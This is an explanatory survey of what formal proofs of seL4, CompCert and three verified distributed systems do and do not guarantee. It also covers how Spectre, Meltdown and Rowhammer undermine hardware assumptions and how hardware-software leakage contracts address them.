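The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that the kernel did not properly save a register called PAR_EL1 when switching between virtual machines on Arm. With the right timing, the operating system inside one virtual machine could overwrite the value that another was about to read. The fault affected verified configurations because the proof assumes that context switching works. The fault had been present on 64-bit Arm since version 9.0.0, released in 2018. Other research groups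 have verified assembly code, but nobody has removed this assumption from seL4's main proof.

**Boot code.** The proof begins after about 1,200 lines of code have set up the kernel at startup, and it assumes they did so correctly. A refinement proof is an induction, and this assumption is its base case. If the boot code left two kernel objects overlapping in memory, for instance, the invariants would be false from the start, so proving that every later step preserves them would not help. The team once verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code, but not the C code. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still lists initialisation among seL4's limitations. A later project, on the teaching kernel xv6, included boot code, address translation and devices in its proof.

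**Caches and address translation.** Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches and recent address translations in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The kernel has to clear these at the right moments. If it reassigns a page of memory from one program to another without clearing the old translation, the first program can still read and write the page. The proof assumes that the operations for managing caches and the TLB are correct and do not affect the kernel's own behavior.

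The more serious of the two faults in July 2026 came from here. A program could ask a 32-bit Arm kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised an exception during the operation and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version had the problem, including the verified ones.

Klein and colleagues had proved in 2009 that the kernel could never crash as long as their assumptions held. The proof revealed many similar missing checks elsewhere in the kernel. But in the model a cache operation cannot fault, so code without this check still matched its specification. The danger was limited in practice because an attacker needed capabilities that the standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give to their components. The proofs still rely on this assumption, and Sillitoe notes that they model caches and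 address translation only abstractly.

**Virtual memory.** The verifiers proved that the kernel sets up address translation correctly for user programs. The kernel's own reads and writes also go through translation, but the model treats the kernel's memory as a flat array. This simplification relies on the kernel mapping its memory at the same place in every address space. The verifiers proved conditions that they believe are sufficient to keep this mapping intact, but Isabelle did not check that they had found all the necessary ones. The Foundation says "you have to trust us" on this. If they missed one, the kernel could write to a different physical address from the one in the proof, and conclusions about anything stored in memory would be unreliable. The team has shown separately that the kernel's own use of address translation can be modelled from first principles.

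**Devices that access memory directly.** Disk controllers and network cards often use direct memory access (DMA) to copy data into memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly. If a faulty driver set a network card to write an incoming packet over the kernel, the kernel's code or data would change even if the processor executed every instruction correctly. Drivers for DMA devices therefore have to be verified for the theorems to carry over, while drivers for other devices can stay untrusted because they cannot break the kernel's security in this way. Some machines have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the proofs take it into account.

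The proof assumes **correct hardware**, meaning that the processor and memory behave as the model predicts, run within their operating conditions, and have not been tampered with. Proofs about processors can reduce this assumption but never remove it. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a capability, a program may gain access that nobody gave it. Rowhammer, an attack covered in a later section, lets ordinary programs cause such flips deliberately.

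### An assumption that is false

The last assumption on the list, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The Foundation comments, "We know this not to be the case."

Suppose component a fills the processor's cache with its own data if a secret bit is 1 and leaves the cache alone if it is 0. When component u runs next, it measures how long its own reads take. They are slower if a pushed u's data out of the cache, which reveals the bit. The model includes neither the cache's contents nor how long a read takes. In the model, the two starting states therefore look the same to u, and the theorem correctly implies that u sees no difference afterwards.

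The theorem holds even if this assumption is false, because the assumption is not one of its premises. The theorem is about all states of the model, so no discovery about real caches can refute it. We need the assumption to infer from the theorem that programs on a real machine can't learn secrets. Without it, we can infer only that they can't learn secrets through the channels in the model. According to the Foundation, these include all storage channels inside the kernel but no timing channels. Leaks like the error code and the temporary counter that Sun and colleagues studied are storage channels, so an engineer looking for leaks in seL4 can concentrate on timing and other physical effects.

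A false assumption about DMA would do much more damage. If a network card overwrites the kernel, the machine reaches states that the model excludes, and functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality can no longer be relied on. When u times its reads, the kernel still meets its specification. Only the account of what u can observe is incomplete, so functional correctness and integrity are unaffected.

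Still, readers can easily miss the narrower conclusion in an announcement. In August 2026 Proofcraft described its new confidentiality result as a proof that the kernel prevents an application "from learning information without authorisation", and linked to the list of assumptions. This is far better than VIPER's publicity, since the proof exists and the exception is public. But a reader who doesn't follow the link will probably believe that seL4 stops timing attacks. The project has added defences against some of these, including Spectre. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes efforts to prove the absence of timing leaks, which rely on a new contract between hardware and software.

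### Which kernels have which proofs

seL4 is a family of kernels built from shared source code, with options for different processors and features. According to seL4 Foundation slides from around the end of 2024, 18 of 32 configurations were verified. By August 2026 the main results were as follows.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
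| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except for the fast path | No | No | No |

The fast path is an optimised route through the kernel for common messages. Mixed-criticality systems run vital and less important tasks on the same processor, as a car might, and need stricter control over timing. Proofcraft is now porting that proof to 64-bit Arm. Even within a row, a proof may cover one board and not another. For example, the 32-bit Arm kernel has all four proofs on the Sabre Lite board, but only functional correctness on the IMX8MM-EVK. No proof yet covers a kernel that uses several processor cores, although work is under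 way.

June Andronick, who runs Proofcraft and worked on the original proof, warns users in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not mean they have a verified kernel. Even with a verified kernel, a system may not be isolated, because its designer may have set it up badly.

### Faults since 2009

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the functional correctness proof was finished, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof was finished. The code is about 10,000 lines long, people have used it for more than fifteen years, and the project runs hundreds of tests on every change. The defect count is the project's own, and it excludes faults like the cache crash, which the Foundation attributes to one of the proof's assumptions. That distinction may not matter to a user whose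 kernel crashes, but the project had published the assumption long before anyone found the fault.

Over the same period, engineers found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out, and some serious ones in unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a null pointer that could crash multicore Arm kernels with virtual machines, a kind of mistake that the 2009 proof excludes. On x86, versions 13 to 15 let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that managed it, run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The unverified configurations contain newer, more complicated features and get less testing, so the proof doesn't fully explain the contrast. But they come from the same project and share much of their code with the verified kernels, which makes this a better comparison than one with an unrelated operating system.

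Attempts to verify more of the kernel still turn up mistakes. The mixed-criticality proofs exposed several of the problems fixed in July 2026. For the following release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the parts of verified kernels that the proofs don't cover. They thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues they fixed.

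## Bugs found in a verified compiler and three verified distributed systems

The seL4 project records its own defects. Two outside teams have audited other verified software and recorded where each bug lay. One team tested many C compilers, including CompCert, a verified compiler first released in 2008 by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria. The other examined three verified distributed systems that keep copies of data on several machines.

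### What CompCert promises

Programmers rely on a compiler to produce machine code that does what their source code says. Let p be a C program and q the assembly code (machine code in readable form) that CompCert produces from it. The theorem that Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, presented amounts to this:

if CompCert turns p into q, and no behaviour of p goes wrong, then every behaviour of q is also a behaviour of p.

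If CompCert successfully compiles a C program that cannot go wrong, its correctness theorem guarantees that every behaviour of the compiled program is one the source program allows. A behaviour is the sequence of a program's inputs and outputs, together with whether it stops, runs forever or goes wrong. This guarantee is a form of refinement, with the source program as the specification. C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so if two arguments each print something, the compiled program may print them in either order. The theorem doesn't guarantee that CompCert will succeed, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

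"Going wrong" means running into undefined behaviour, an operation to which the C language gives no meaning. Consider this function:

```
int f(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

A signed 32-bit integer can be at most 2,147,483,647. If x has that value, x + 1 overflows. On most processors the sum wraps around to −2,147,483,648, which would make f return 0. Several major compilers assume that overflow never happens and simplify the comparison to 1. Both results are correct, because the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined and so allows any behavior.

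CompCert makes this overflow wrap around, but it leaves other errors undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. Attackers often exploit such writes to take over a program. If p contains one, the theorem doesn't cover what q does afterwards. To guarantee anything about q, one must first prove that p never goes wrong, as seL4's verifiers did for their kernel.

In 2011, CompCert translated programs in small steps through eleven languages, from C to assembly, with a refinement proof for each step. Leroy put the whole effort at 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that an earlier version had about 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of proof.

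### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. The correct checksum isn't known in advance, so they compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version prints a different checksum from the others, that compiler is probably at fault.

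This method works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between permitted options. Csmith therefore had to generate programs that avoided undefined behaviour and whose checksums did not depend on unspecified behaviour. For example, it put checks around arithmetic that might overflow and tracked where each pointer could point.

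The team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source ones. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Each of the commercial compilers did both within a few hours.

CompCert was one of the eleven. Its first silent error concerned this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
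    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The function should always return 1, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1 and both are greater than −1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors made it return 0, apparently because it compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. The front end converts the text of a C program into the form the proof starts from. Leroy later extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

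Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the processor. One PowerPC instruction stores an offset in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a value below −32,768, but CompCert generated an offset of −44,432. The proof still held because the model set no limit on the offset. The assembler, which turns assembly into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no errors in its verified optimisation steps, although they found errors in the optimisation steps of all the other compilers. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find wrong-code errors using Csmith, their random program generator.

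This is good evidence for the proof, because the team had tuned Csmith to exercise exactly those steps. But CompCert also optimises less than GCC and LLVM, so it has fewer opportunities for mistakes. Csmith didn't generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or strings, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well any of the compilers handled these.

### Later bugs in CompCert

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews everything CompCert's theorem relies on, as well as the bugs that developers had fixed over the years. It too reports no problems in the verified parts.

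Most of the bugs were in CompCert's last stage, where unverified OCaml code expands some instructions into several simpler ones and prints the assembly text. One bug printed the arguments of a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. In another, the code for copying a block of memory incorrectly checked whether two registers were the same, so CompCert silently produced wrong programs for four families of processors.

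A few mistakes had not yet caused any harm. CompCert's model of assembly lists which registers each compound instruction overwrites, and on three kinds of processor the list was incomplete. CompCert happened never to keep anything important in the registers missing from the list. If a developer had added a common optimisation that leaves a function's return address in its register instead of saving it to memory, the proof would still have succeeded, but some compiled functions would have returned to the wrong place.

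The front end also occasionally misinterpreted C. One test program had a global array of three bytes and a local array of four with the same name, and CompCert gave the size of the global array as the size of the local one. Such disagreements about what C means are one reason seL4's developers kept GCC and checked its output by translation validation. Monniaux and Boulmé quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, as saying that he could not be certain CompCert's assumptions about C matched those in the kernel's Isabelle proofs.

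Researchers often worry more about Coq itself and the tool that translates Coq programs into OCaml. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that had made CompCert produce wrong code. They thought it very unlikely that someone would accidentally prove a false theorem about a compiler without noticing. They recommended testing the printing code case by case and testing the model of assembly against real processors.

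CompCert's developers have also extended the proof to more of the compiler. According to the CompCert project's website, they added a verified parser in 2014 and verified handling of bit fields (variables that occupy only part of a machine word) in 2021. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes similar work on memory copying, the operation that had gone wrong on four families of processors. Berard and Kreckel's employer, Framatome, uses CompCert for software that shuts down nuclear reactors in an emergency, and this software copies a lot of data. In a research version of the compiler, Berard and Kreckel replaced the unverified expansion of memory copies with a verified one, which also allowed faster instructions.

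Bugs still appear in the unproved parts. AbsInt's release notes for *CompCert 3.17*, from February 2026, list several front-end mistakes, including one in how it converted values in "switch" statements. A month later CompCert qualified for use in a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, makers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler as evidence towards certification.

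### What the theorem doesn't carry down to machine code

CompCert's theorem covers only inputs and outputs, so the compiled program can differ from the source in other ways that matter for security, such as timing. A compiler that turned the repaired password check back into the leaky one would still satisfy the theorem.

Ruling this out requires a second theorem, which compares pairs of executions. If changing the secrets never changes the source program's leakage trace, it must never change the compiled program's trace either. The compiled trace may still differ from the source trace. For instance, the compiler may remove some memory accesses by keeping a variable in a register, as long as this doesn't depend on secrets.

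In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) proved such a theorem for a slightly modified version of CompCert. They removed possible sources of leaks from the compiler, added leakage to the definitions of its intermediate languages, and reused as much of the original proof as they could. The theorem shows that the compiler does not add leaks of the kinds covered by the model.

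Hostile code is another problem. If a C file keeps a key in a private variable and never exposes it, code in other files cannot read the key without undefined behaviour. But after compilation all the code shares one memory, and a malicious library written in machine code can read the key from its address. Since 2016 CompCert's theorem has covered programs made of several files, provided CompCert compiled them all. It does not cover code from elsewhere, hostile or not.

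Secure compilation is the study of compilers that keep a program's protections intact even when attackers supply some of the machine code. A common goal is full abstraction. A compiler is fully abstract if, for any two components A and B,

no source program can tell A from B exactly when no machine-code program can tell compiled A from compiled B.

Suppose A and B are two versions of the file, identical except for their keys. No well-defined C program can tell them apart, but the malicious library can, so an ordinary C compiler is not fully abstract. A fully abstract compiler would have to stop the library from reading the key, perhaps with inserted checks or hardware protection. Even then, the guarantee would depend on what the definition allows attackers to observe. If the model's machine language has no clock, the key could still leak through timing.

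*SECOMP* (2024) extends CompCert to programs divided into compartments that can interact only through procedure calls and returns that their interfaces allow. Its guarantee resembles full abstraction but covers only safety properties, which rule out certain events in any single execution, so it doesn't cover secrecy. If one compartment writes past the end of an array, an attacker may take over that compartment, but the others keep their guarantees. CompCert's original theorem gives no guarantee about any part of the program after such an error. SECOMP's proof uses an assembly language with built-in compartments, which a real machine needs some way to enforce.

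### Three verified distributed systems

Large online services keep copies of their data on several machines so they can keep running if one machine fails. The machines exchange messages to keep the copies consistent, following a protocol such as Paxos or Raft. These protocols are hard to implement because messages can arrive late or in the wrong order and machines can crash at any point.

By 2017 researchers had published three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi are meant to provide linearizability, which means the group of machines behaves like a single server handling one request at a time. Chapar is meant to provide causal consistency, a weaker property under which anyone who can see an update can also see the earlier updates that led to it.

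For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems. They read the code, specifications and documentation, noted what the developers had assumed, and tried to break each assumption. They also wrote a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made the operating system return errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also checked all three for bugs known from unverified systems.

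"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Most were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system.

| System | Shim layer | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

**A shim-layer bug.** Chapar's servers sent updates to each other over UDP, a simple network protocol that sometimes loses or duplicates packets. The proof assumed a reliable network. Fonseca and colleagues exploited the difference as follows:

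1. Client A stores "NA" under the name "key", then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to another server. That server checks only whether it has already received everything the update depends on. It has, so it applies the update again, and "key" goes back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" and then reads "NA".

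Client C can now see the reply but not the request that led to it, which causal consistency forbids. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their proof assumes. That is true, but the assumption was false for their program. They suggested several fixes, including no longer using UDP.

Some of Verdi's bugs were just as serious. To save disk space, Verdi periodically replaced its log with a snapshot of the data, but it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. Verdi also separated commands with spaces and line breaks, so a client could hide extra commands inside what looked like a single request. Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang, which is especially bad in systems meant to survive failures.

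IronFleet's specification had a bug: it did not require the server to ignore duplicate requests. Suppose a client asks a server to add one to a counter, gets no reply and sends the request again. If both requests arrive, the server should ignore the second. IronFleet's server did this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of it to turn the feature off, the verifier still accepted the program. They also proved from the specification that a single request could leave the counter at any value.

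IronFleet's developers already knew that the specification did not require the server to handle each request exactly once. They did not consider this a bug, because their definition of linearizability did not include that requirement, and they added a comment to explain this. Nobody using IronFleet's server would have noticed anything wrong, but a programmer who relied on the word "linearizability" could have expected a guarantee that the proof did not give.

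**A verification-tool bug.** IronFleet was written in Dafny, a language whose verifier passes logical questions to the solver Z3. A build tool, NuBuild, ran Dafny on each file. If Z3 crashed, Dafny first printed its usual summary with no errors and then a message that the prover had died. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary and reported success. The copy of Z3 that came with IronFleet always crashed because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries. With that copy, NuBuild would approve any program, including one that asserted that false was true.

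Fonseca and colleagues fixed this by having NuBuild check for the crash message first. A related bug made Dafny report success when a user interrupted it. Both bugs could mislead a developer as badly as a soundness bug, although neither was in the part of the verifier that does the logical reasoning.

### How much the proofs helped

None of the 16 bugs was a mistake in the verified protocols. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra) and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. This suggests that the proofs worked, although the unverified systems had far more features and users.

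A verified component can violate a property its developers proved only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a matching mistake that keeps the verifier from detecting the first. A single mistake in the unverified shim layer is enough to cause a failure.

One of Verdi's crashes is harder to classify. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests while offline, another server had to list them all. The function that built the list called itself once for each item and ran out of stack memory. The recovering server could crash the other servers one after another in the same way. Coq had generated this function from verified code, and with unlimited memory it would have computed the right list. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably counted the bug as part of the shim layer's runtime, but the claim that the verified code had no bugs holds only for the properties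 that somebody proved.

The 12 protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the 555 reports in the sample. Storage on individual machines accounted for 230, and management tools for another 160. Even a perfect proof of the protocol would have left nearly all the reported bugs in place, though a protocol bug may do more damage than a typical fault in a management tool.

CompCert's proof covers a much larger share of what can go wrong, because optimisation is one of the main sources of compiler bugs. Judging a proof by that share seems better than counting the bugs that remain. As Donaldson points out, the number of bugs testers find depends on how reliable the system already is as well as on how good their tests are.

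### Testing what the proof trusts

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests, PK, that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Since they had found no mistakes in the verified protocols, they tested only the parts around the protocols. To test the shim layer, they replaced the verified program with small test programs that check whether messages and logs stay intact despite network and disk faults. To test the verification tools, they supplied files that should fail verification, so a verifier that accepts one has a bug.

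To look for gaps in a specification, the researchers deliberately damaged the implementation and ran the verifier again. If the verifier accepts the damaged version, the specification doesn't require whatever the damage removed. Finding IronFleet's missing requirement this way took between 18 and about 8,000 random changes on average, depending on the function, and a person had to choose which functions to change.

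They also recommended proving more of the shim layer. Verified code for communication would have prevented five of its eleven bugs, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. The obstacle has always been the amount of work involved, which is now shrinking. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an April 2026 essay by one of the developers of the verified compiler CertiRocq, reports that an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof for one of the compiler's steps in about four days. A comparable proof had taken its author several months to write by hand.

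Testing is useful even for code with a complete proof. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers ran it alongside an unverified program for the same job on about 64 million deliberately altered inputs. The tests checked whether the compiled C code behaved on a real machine as the proof assumed. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The tests exposed five of the numbered bugs in the unverified checker, two of which the developers found only this way.

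## Spectre and Rowhammer: hardware that breaks what software proofs assume

All the software proofs so far assume that the processor and memory behave as the verifiers modelled them. Rowhammer, which researchers made public in 2014, shows that memory chips can violate their specification. If a program opens one row of a chip often enough, bits in neighbouring rows can change without any program writing to them. Spectre, announced in January 2018, works on processors that follow their specification exactly. The specification covers what each instruction computes but not how long it takes, and secrets leak through the timing.

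A violated specification does more damage to proofs than an incomplete one, and it is harder to repair.

### How a bounds check can leak

A processor's instruction set architecture (ISA) specifies how each instruction changes the registers and memory. It doesn't specify how long instructions take, so that designers can make chips faster. For example, a read may take hundreds of cycles from main memory but only a few from the cache. Processors also save time at branches through speculative execution. If the result of a comparison isn't available yet, the processor predicts it and starts on the instructions that would come next. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

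Consider this fragment, simplified from an example that Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, use:

```
if y < size_A:
    x = A[y]
    temp = B[x * 64]
```

The comparison is a bounds check, which stops the program from reading past the end of array A. Suppose that y is too large and that a secret is stored where A[y] would be. If the processor wrongly predicts that y is in range, it reads the secret into x, then reads an entry of B whose position depends on x. It soon discards both values, but the entry of B stays in the cache. An attacker who can time memory reads may be able to work out which entry it was and so learn x.

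Kocher, Horn and colleagues demonstrated this in *Spectre Attacks* (2018). They wrote a victim program containing secrets and read its entire memory. They also showed that JavaScript on a web page could get around the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a page's code away from other data.

Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues described a related attack in *Meltdown* (2018). In Spectre, the victim's own code reads a secret it has permission to read, whereas in Meltdown the attacker's program tries to read kernel memory. The processor raises an exception, as the ISA requires. But on vulnerable processors, later instructions can use the forbidden value and leave a trace of it in the cache before the exception takes effect.

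Operating systems of the time made this worse by keeping the kernel's memory mapped in every program's address space, which saved work when switching between programs. On Linux and OS X, the kernel's mappings included all of the machine's physical memory, so any program could read all of it. Developers fixed this by removing the kernel from each program's address space. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) recounts that they had already devised this technique to stop a different side-channel attack on the kernel. The fix doesn't stop Spectre, because the victim in a Spectre attack is allowed to read the data it leaks.

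### Which theorems survive

Functional correctness holds under both attacks. A refinement proof compares the results and machine states that the ISA describes, and the processor gets these right. A program compiled with CompCert still gives the results its source code allows. Integrity also holds, since neither attack changes data.

Confidentiality theorems are still true of their models, but we can infer much less from them about real machines. On a processor vulnerable to Meltdown, for example, a program could read another's memory even if a verified kernel such as seL4 had set up every address translation correctly. The seL4 project had always excluded timing channels from its confidentiality claim, so neither Spectre nor Meltdown contradicted that claim.

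Spectre was a more serious problem in one respect for proofs about constant-time code, because those proofs were meant to deal with timing. Such a proof shows that a program's branches and memory addresses don't depend on secrets. When y is out of range in the fragment above, ordinary execution never touches A or B, so the leakage trace contains only the outcome of the branch, which is the same whatever the secret is. The fragment meets the constant-time condition but still leaks, because the trace leaves out instructions that the processor ran by mistake.

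Timing assumptions can also be wrong without speculative execution. The verified cryptographic library HACL* assumes that multiplying two integers always takes the same time. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) point out in *Granite* that this is false on some Arm and i386 processors.

Meltdown is harder to classify than Spectre. The processor raises the exception and leaves no forbidden value in a register, so its results match what the ISA specifies. But anyone who reads in a manual that user programs cannot access kernel memory would naturally assume that the memory's contents stay secret. The ISA was at best incomplete on a point that every operating system relied on.

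### Specifying what each instruction may reveal

Guarnieri and colleagues proposed to fill the gap with hardware–software contracts, which add to the ISA a statement of what each instruction may reveal. Programmers must keep secrets out of anything the contract allows to leak, and chip designers must ensure that nothing else leaks.

Let s be a starting state of the machine, including the program. Write C(s) for the contract trace, which is the list of everything the contract says the program reveals as it runs one instruction at a time. Write H(s) for what an attacker observes of the real processor, cycle by cycle. According to Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, the processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states s and t with the same initial contents in their caches, predictors and other hidden parts,

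if C(s) = C(t), then H(s) = H(t).

So an attacker can tell two runs apart only if they differ in something the contract lists. Like noninterference, this is a property of pairs of runs.

Reineke illustrates the condition with a processor that has only two instructions. One loads a constant into a register, and the other divides one register by another. Executing a division takes 32 cycles, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The attacker can see when each instruction finishes.

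A contract fails if division reveals only the dividend under it, because dividing 0 by 0 and 0 by 42 gives the same contract trace, but the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32. A contract that reveals the divisor succeeds, and so does a more precise one that reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The more precise contract is more useful because it allows a program to safely divide by a secret number that is always at least 2.

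A contract lets programmers combine proofs about software and hardware without reasoning about caches. Suppose a programmer has proved that a program's contract trace doesn't depend on its secrets, and take two starting states that differ only in those secrets. The software proof shows that the contract traces are equal, and the hardware proof then shows that the attacker's observations are equal. However, the condition compares states whose caches start out the same, so it doesn't cover secrets that an earlier program left in the cache.

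Constant-time programming has an implicit contract that lists the branches and memory addresses of ordinary execution. Processors that speculate violate this contract. In the Spectre fragment, two starting states that differ only in the secret beyond the end of A have the same contract trace but leave different entries of B in the cache.

One solution is a weaker contract whose traces also include the branches and addresses on wrongly predicted paths. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a model of a speculative processor satisfies such a contract. The fragment then counts as insecure under this contract because its trace includes an address that depends on the secret. The programmer has to fix it, for example by inserting an instruction that blocks speculation.

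The other solution is to change the processor so that data it reads only speculatively never leaks. Guarnieri and colleagues examined several proposed hardware defences and found that they secured sandboxes but not constant-time programs. A sandbox has to stop untrusted code from reading outside its own region, and ordinary bounds checks do this if speculatively read data can't leak. Constant-time cryptographic code reads its key legitimately, so it could still leak the key on a wrongly predicted path.

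A claim that a processor satisfies a contract means little unless we know which contract. Every processor satisfies a contract that allows it to leak everything, and no program with secrets is secure under that contract.

### Checking processor designs against contracts

*Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that derives a leakage contract from a processor's design. The user supplies a list of possible leaks. The tool simulates many pairs of short programs and chooses leaks from the list that account for every difference in timing. It then searches for a pair whose timing difference the contract misses. If it finds one, it chooses again. When it finds no more, it tries to prove that the contract holds for runs of any length.

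This succeeded for six small RISC-V designs, each in less than 48 hours. Three of the designs leak only through control flow. The other three are versions of Ibex, a core suitable for commercial products, and they also reveal whether a divisor is zero and whether some memory accesses are aligned.

One version of Ibex has a tiny cache that reveals only whether the program has just used the same address. The menu did not include this leak, so the tool had to choose a contract that reveals the full address of every load. The attacker could distinguish only about 58% of the test pairs that this contract treated as distinguishable, compared with over 99% for the other five designs. A programmer who followed the contract would be safe but would have to avoid many harmless programs.

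These designs execute instructions in order. Faster processors execute them out of order and use a reorder buffer to keep track of those in progress. In *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024), Tan, Yang and colleagues put two copies of a processor side by side, gave them different secrets, and used a model checker (a program that searches a system's possible states) to look for any program that would make them behave differently. They reported these results for the sandboxing contract:

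| Design | Lines of Verilog | Reorder buffer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodor | 2,700 | None | Proof |
| Small test core with a Spectre defence | 1,000 | 4 entries | Proof |
| Ridecore | 8,100 | 8 entries | Attack found |
| BOOM, small version | 136,000 | 32 entries | Attacks found |

Verilog is a language for describing circuits, and BOOM is an open-source out-of-order processor that researchers often use. The first attack on BOOM involved speculation after a misaligned memory access. An earlier verification method had missed it because its users had to name the source of speculation in advance, and they had named only branches. When Tan and colleagues excluded the attacks they had found and searched again, the model checker ran out of time without finding another attack or completing a proof. The time needed for a proof grew exponentially with the size of the reorder buffer, which usually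 has more than 100 entries in a real processor.

Dong, Wang and colleagues, in *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, extended such proofs to every size of BOOM. They noticed that most of the model checker's computation went into facts about how the reorder buffer and similar parts work, few of which the security proof needed. They replaced these parts with black boxes whose outputs depend only on the inputs received so far, so two copies of a box that have received the same inputs give the same outputs, whatever the box computes. They used the model checker to separately verify the replacements that needed justification.

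They also redesigned the Spectre defence to make it easier to verify, so that its security no longer depended on the order in which the reorder buffer completes instructions. The proof for the largest BOOM took 2 hours and 51 minutes. It covers the processor core and allows the memory system to return any data.

The defence in that proof conservatively holds back all speculatively loaded data until the load is certain to commit. A more efficient defence holds data back only from instructions that could leak it. Dong and colleagues have a proof of this second defence only for a cut-down BOOM with a four-entry reorder buffer, and the proof relies on extra assumptions that they identified by hand.

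*Realizing Effective Microarchitectures for In-Core Secure Speculation Schemes* (2025) measured three designs for secure speculation on BOOM and found performance losses of 22%, 27% and 35%, higher than earlier estimates. Few chip makers would accept such losses unless customers demanded the protection.

Some proofs about BOOM concern a simpler property. *H-Houdini* presents a method for finding a set of instructions that never leak their operands, and applies it to all sizes of BOOM. But Reineke notes that the set excludes branches and memory accesses even when they involve only public data, so most useful programs need instructions outside it.

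### A proof down to the circuit

Lau and colleagues verified a much smaller processor than BOOM but proved a stronger theorem. Their processor has a four-stage pipeline with branch prediction, interrupts, and input and output. They proved in Rocq that it computes the right results and that its cycle-by-cycle timing depends only on what the contract lists.

The proof about timing compares the processor with a shadow copy that receives no secrets. The shadow copy runs on dummy data. Whenever a choice in the real processor affects timing, the shadow copy gets the relevant fact from the contract trace, such as which way a branch went or whether a number in a multiplication is zero. The verifiers proved that the two always take the same time, so the real processor's timing cannot depend on any information the shadow copy lacks.

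Ordinary refinement would have missed some leaks. The ISA allows a processor to delay an interrupt, so a processor that took interrupts immediately only when a secret bit was 1 would leak the bit and still refine the ISA. This is the problem in Clarkson and Schneider's secret-bit example. Lau and colleagues solved it by requiring all such choices to depend only on public information.

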